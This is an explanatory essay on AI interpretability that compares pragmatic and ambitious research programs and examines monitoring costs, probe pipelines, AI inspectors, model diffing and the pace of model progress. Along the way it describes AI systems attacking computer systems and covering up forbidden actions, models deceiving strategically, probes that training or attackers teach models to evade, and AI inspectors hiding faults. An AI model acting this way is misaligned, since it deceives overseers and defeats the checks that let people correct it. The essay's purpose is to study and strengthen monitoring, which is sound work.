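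Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the team's approach. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still fail on a model that deceives strategically. Researchers can reduce this risk by looking for ways to fool their own benchmarks, but they may not think of them all.

Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about whether the team was giving up too much. One argued that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton couldn't have predicted how mechanics would be used before he invented it. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. A long-time skeptic of reverse-engineering welcomed the change and thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

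### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal view, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each statement reveals a little, but the overall picture can mislead, while a debugger can show a programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future systems will differ greatly from current ones, so a developer who doesn't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

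Research on agents supports this last point. The web-agent probe lost accuracy when the prompt format changed, and the direction for true answers reversed during some conversations. The researchers noticed both changes only because they tested for them. They might have predicted them if they had better understood what the probes were detecting.

Gao thinks the ambitious program has good ways of measuring progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations and see how much worse the model performs. Every technique currently scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, and coverage by that standard has stayed at zero as models have grown. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and make them stricter over time.

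Researchers have made progress on weaker tests. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between names used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and left out the feed-forward blocks. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. But they trained new models from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the comparison is between different models as well as different methods. Gao hopes this work could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, a model OpenAI released in 2018.

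One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Requiring only that a person could answer any particular question, given enough time, doesn't solve the problem, because to answer perfectly they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might invalidate the answer. If the goal is only more robust answers than before, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach.

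Another commenter's argument seems to be the strongest practical one for ambition. If developers act on a warning signal, for example by training a model until the signal stops, they may teach the model to avoid triggering it. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over training. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and might let developers fix the cause, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

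The pragmatic approach has the better case for the next year or two. It has already changed what a company concluded about a model it was about to release, while the ambitious approach has yet to explain an agent. Over a longer period, the two approaches are much more evenly matched, because simple tools could fail without warning. Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering one bet among several and don't want it to stop. But they want to judge it by results on practical tasks, which could deprive work of support when it teaches researchers something true about models but doesn't yet outperform a simple probe on any task.

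### Anthropic's shift to the next 18 months

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey says the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying model cognition at other levels of description.

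Some of Lindsey's reasons come from recent incidents at the company. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the context influenced it, and interpretability is a natural way to find out. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models learn to do more without it, so Anthropic wants monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey also wants to predict how a change in training will affect a model's alignment.

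Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An alarm is therefore a good reason to look at a session more closely, but other safeguards are still needed to catch problems the monitors miss.

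The UK's AI Security Institute was similarly cautious a day earlier, writing in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### What it costs to read a long run

Cost is one reason why monitors can't simply read everything. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate can be up to 500 tokens long. For a run of a million tokens, describing every activation at just one layer could require

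1,000,000 × 500 = 500 million tokens

The model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study, so each token it writes takes roughly as much computation as a token in the original run. Inspecting a single layer could therefore take about 500 times as much computation as the run. The descriptions would total around 375 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 25,000 hours to read them, or more than 12 working years.

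Reading a sample of 50 tokens is feasible, but it covers only 0.005% of the run. A random sample that size would include part of a 40-token remark about 0.2% of the time.

A probe, by contrast, needs very little computation. Applying one to an activation of 8,000 numbers takes about 16,000 operations. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 200 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Applying the probe to all million tokens therefore takes about 16 billion operations, less than a tenth of what the model needs for a single token.

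Even a thousand probes would take only as much computation as 80 tokens of the run. It is harder to think of a thousand questions and collect reliable training examples for each. A thousand probes would also raise about a thousand false alarms in this run if each wrongly flagged one token in a million.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes the J++ lens, which identifies the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce. An earlier version averaged measurements, some of them very noisy, from many positions in many texts. The new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

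The J++ lens still needs only one linear map per layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, scoring every word would take about 1.6 billion operations per token, or less than 1% of the model's own computation. But the lens outputs a list of words. "Refund", "duplicate" and "clock" might all rank high while the billing agent reads a failed test, and an inspector would still have to guess how the agent had connected them.

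Companies can also save resource-intensive methods for suspicious cases. OpenAI does this with its internal traffic, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026). Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

In a similar but hypothetical system, probes flag 1,000 of 100,000 runs, a reviewing model passes on 100 of those, and an agent sends 10 to people. This keeps the review workload manageable, but if each of the three automatic stages passes on 90% of the real problems it receives, people will see only 73% of them. A problem that the probes can't detect will never reach the more careful stages. To find such problems, a company also has to inspect some runs that no probe flagged. OpenAI audits its internal traffic and tests its monitors with recorded incidents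 and simulated attacks.

An inspector can also choose which tokens to examine instead of sampling them at random. If the million-token run contains 2,000 tool calls, describing one activation just before each call takes at most a million tokens, about the length of the run. This covers every moment when the agent was about to affect something outside the model. It could still miss the reasoning behind an action, because a model can settle on an action much earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently worked out its answer of 491 before it called the tool that returned 492.

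### AI systems as inspectors

Interpretability has always needed more labor than people can supply. In 2025, Wiblin described the field as having hundreds of researchers. If 500 people each labeled 100 features a day, a billion features would take 20,000 working days, or about 80 years. The developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

AI systems can do much of this work. Amodei describes how Anthropic used an AI system to identify what the features in its models meant. Nanda and colleagues say one of the field's successes is that agents can now carry out some investigations themselves, and Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale no human team could manage. The best reason to think interpretability could catch up is that more computing power allows more agents to work on it, and those agents improve whenever models do.

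The results are hard to check. Suppose AI inspectors write ten million explanations, and people check 300 chosen at random and find no mistakes. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the explanations, or 100,000, are wrong. A dangerous behavior might depend on just a few of those.

Some explanations can be checked without trusting whoever wrote them. If an inspector reports that a neuron responds to refund requests, a simple program can test this on new text. If the report also says that the neuron made the agent approve a refund, another program can switch the neuron off and check whether the decision changes. Gao's test of replacing activations with predicted ones works the same way on a larger scale. An AI inspector could get much better at passing such tests by practicing, and its explanations would probably improve too.

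It is much harder to check a report that the agent was trying to deceive someone, or that nothing else in the network affected the decision, because there is no known correct answer to compare either claim with. An AI inspector could write a convincing but mistaken report, and a more capable inspector could be more convincing. If the inspector is a copy of the model under inspection, it may miss the same things the model does, or have the same reasons to hide them. An older model from another company would be more independent, but it might not understand what it was inspecting.

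A company could measure part of this problem by regularly including models with planted faults among those an AI inspector checks, without telling the inspector. This would give a fresh estimate of how many faults of those kinds the inspector misses, and the company could repeat the test whenever it replaced the inspector. People would still have to design the faults and keep them realistic, and an inspector that recognized the planted cases might examine them more carefully.

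### Inspecting only what changed

Inspectors can also save work by comparing a new version with one they have already examined. Researchers call this model diffing. For a model that has received some extra training, it can work as follows:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same texts.
2. Record both models' activations at the same layer and token, and subtract the old from the new.
3. Look for a pattern in the differences, for example by averaging them or by finding which features became stronger.
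4. Add the pattern to the old model's activations, or remove it from the new model's, and see whether the behavior changes as expected.

With h for an activation, the difference on a text x is

Δ(x) = h_new(x) − h_old(x)

If the extra training made the billing agent more willing to trust its notes, Δ might be large when the agent reads them and close to zero elsewhere. The inspector could then focus on a small part of the model's behavior. The last step matters because a difference in activations may not affect what the model does.

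Subtraction works because extra training usually changes the weights only a little, so a given direction keeps roughly the same meaning. If two models were trained from different random starting points, the 512th number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the 512th in the other's. To compare them, researchers can train one sparse autoencoder on both models, with a shared list of features but separate directions for each model. A feature that has a direction in only one of them may represent something new. However, this comparison misses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which could include the most important change.

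Interpretability has worked well when the change to a model was narrow, as in the 33 altered models that Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined. Nanda and colleagues also list interpreting what a model learned in fine-tuning among the field's achievements. A commercial update is harder to interpret because it covers many topics at once.

Model diffing also inherits whatever the first inspection missed. Suppose the first version of a model has 20 serious faults, and inspectors find and fix 10. Each of the next ten updates adds 2 more, and diffing catches 90% of these. After the tenth update, 12 faults remain:

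10 left from the first version + 10 × 2 × 10% = 12

The inspectors did very well on every update, but 10 of the 12 remaining faults have been there since the beginning. Comparing versions doesn't reveal these faults because they never changed. Only another full inspection, preferably with different methods, could find them.

An update can also make an old fault more harmful. The first version of the billing agent's model might have treated anything in its notes as true, which did little harm because it rarely read them. If an update made it read the notes before every change, a comparison of the two versions would show better use of memory, and an inspector could reasonably approve the update. The danger would come from the old and new habits together, much as updates to an agent's memory and prompt can be safe separately but unsafe in combination.

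To conclude that a new version is safe, an inspector would therefore need to know that the old version was safe and that the change was safe in combination with everything already there. Current methods can't establish even the first. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes making credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even when the weights are public.

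The result of a comparison also has to reach the people who rely on the system. *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses a problem the philosopher Hatherley defined in 2025: experts can't explain, in general, why a new version of a model answers the same input differently from the old one. Sometimes the explanation is buried in technical documents, or split between departments, or nobody can find it before a decision is due. For example, if the billing agent starts refusing a type of refund on Monday, an accurate explanation in Friday's release notes doesn't help the person answering customers on Tuesday.

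Comparing versions is much easier for the parts of an agent that consist of text. An ordinary program can list every line that changed in the notes file, the standing instructions and the tools' code. An inspector could read those changes every morning and look up older lines whenever a new one seemed to depend on them.

### When models improve twice as fast

All of these methods have to keep up with models that are improving faster than before. In November 2026 METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research.

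If the faster rate continues, models will improve as much over Lindsey's horizon of 6 to 18 months as they previously did in 12 to 36 months. A tool that takes 18 months to develop may have to work on models that, at the old pace, would have been three years away. Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years for a reliable "MRI" therefore looks less reassuring, unless interpretability has sped up too.

Faster progress most directly harms timeliness. An eight-week inspection fits between releases that are twelve weeks apart. If improvements of the same size start to arrive every six weeks, inspectors must work faster, skip versions or rely on comparisons with the last model they examined. The effect on coverage and detection is less clear, because METR measured how well models do certain tasks, and a model that does them twice as well isn't necessarily twice as hard to understand or twice as likely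 to have a serious fault.

AI assistance could speed up interpretability by as much or more, but only if checking doesn't hold it back. Let c be the share of the work that people must still do at their old speed, and suppose AI does the rest ten times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (c + (1 − c)/10)

If people need to do 20% of the interpretability work, it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If they need to do half, it goes only 1.8 times as fast, which is less than the doubling METR found. The speedup matches that doubling when people do about 44% of the work. Even then, interpretability would only avoid losing ground faster than before, and it would still have to close the existing gap.

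There is some reason to expect c to be high. AI progress has been fastest on tasks with a clear measure of success, and METR's estimate is specifically about such tasks. Finding whether a neuron responds to refunds is one of them, but deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone is not, at least until researchers find a better way to check the answer. Nobody has published a measurement of c, so this is an informed guess.

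Companies could publish figures that would help settle the question. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents' actions and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. Developers could usefully add how long a full inspection of a model takes and how many versions they released or used internally in the meantime.

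Developers have more control over timeliness than over the other two standards, because they can delay a release until inspectors have finished and keep the weights of old models for later investigation. The company with the billing agent could freeze the notes file between inspections. The agent would then start every session with notes that someone had read, but it would forget whatever it had learned since the last inspection, including which mistakes to avoid.
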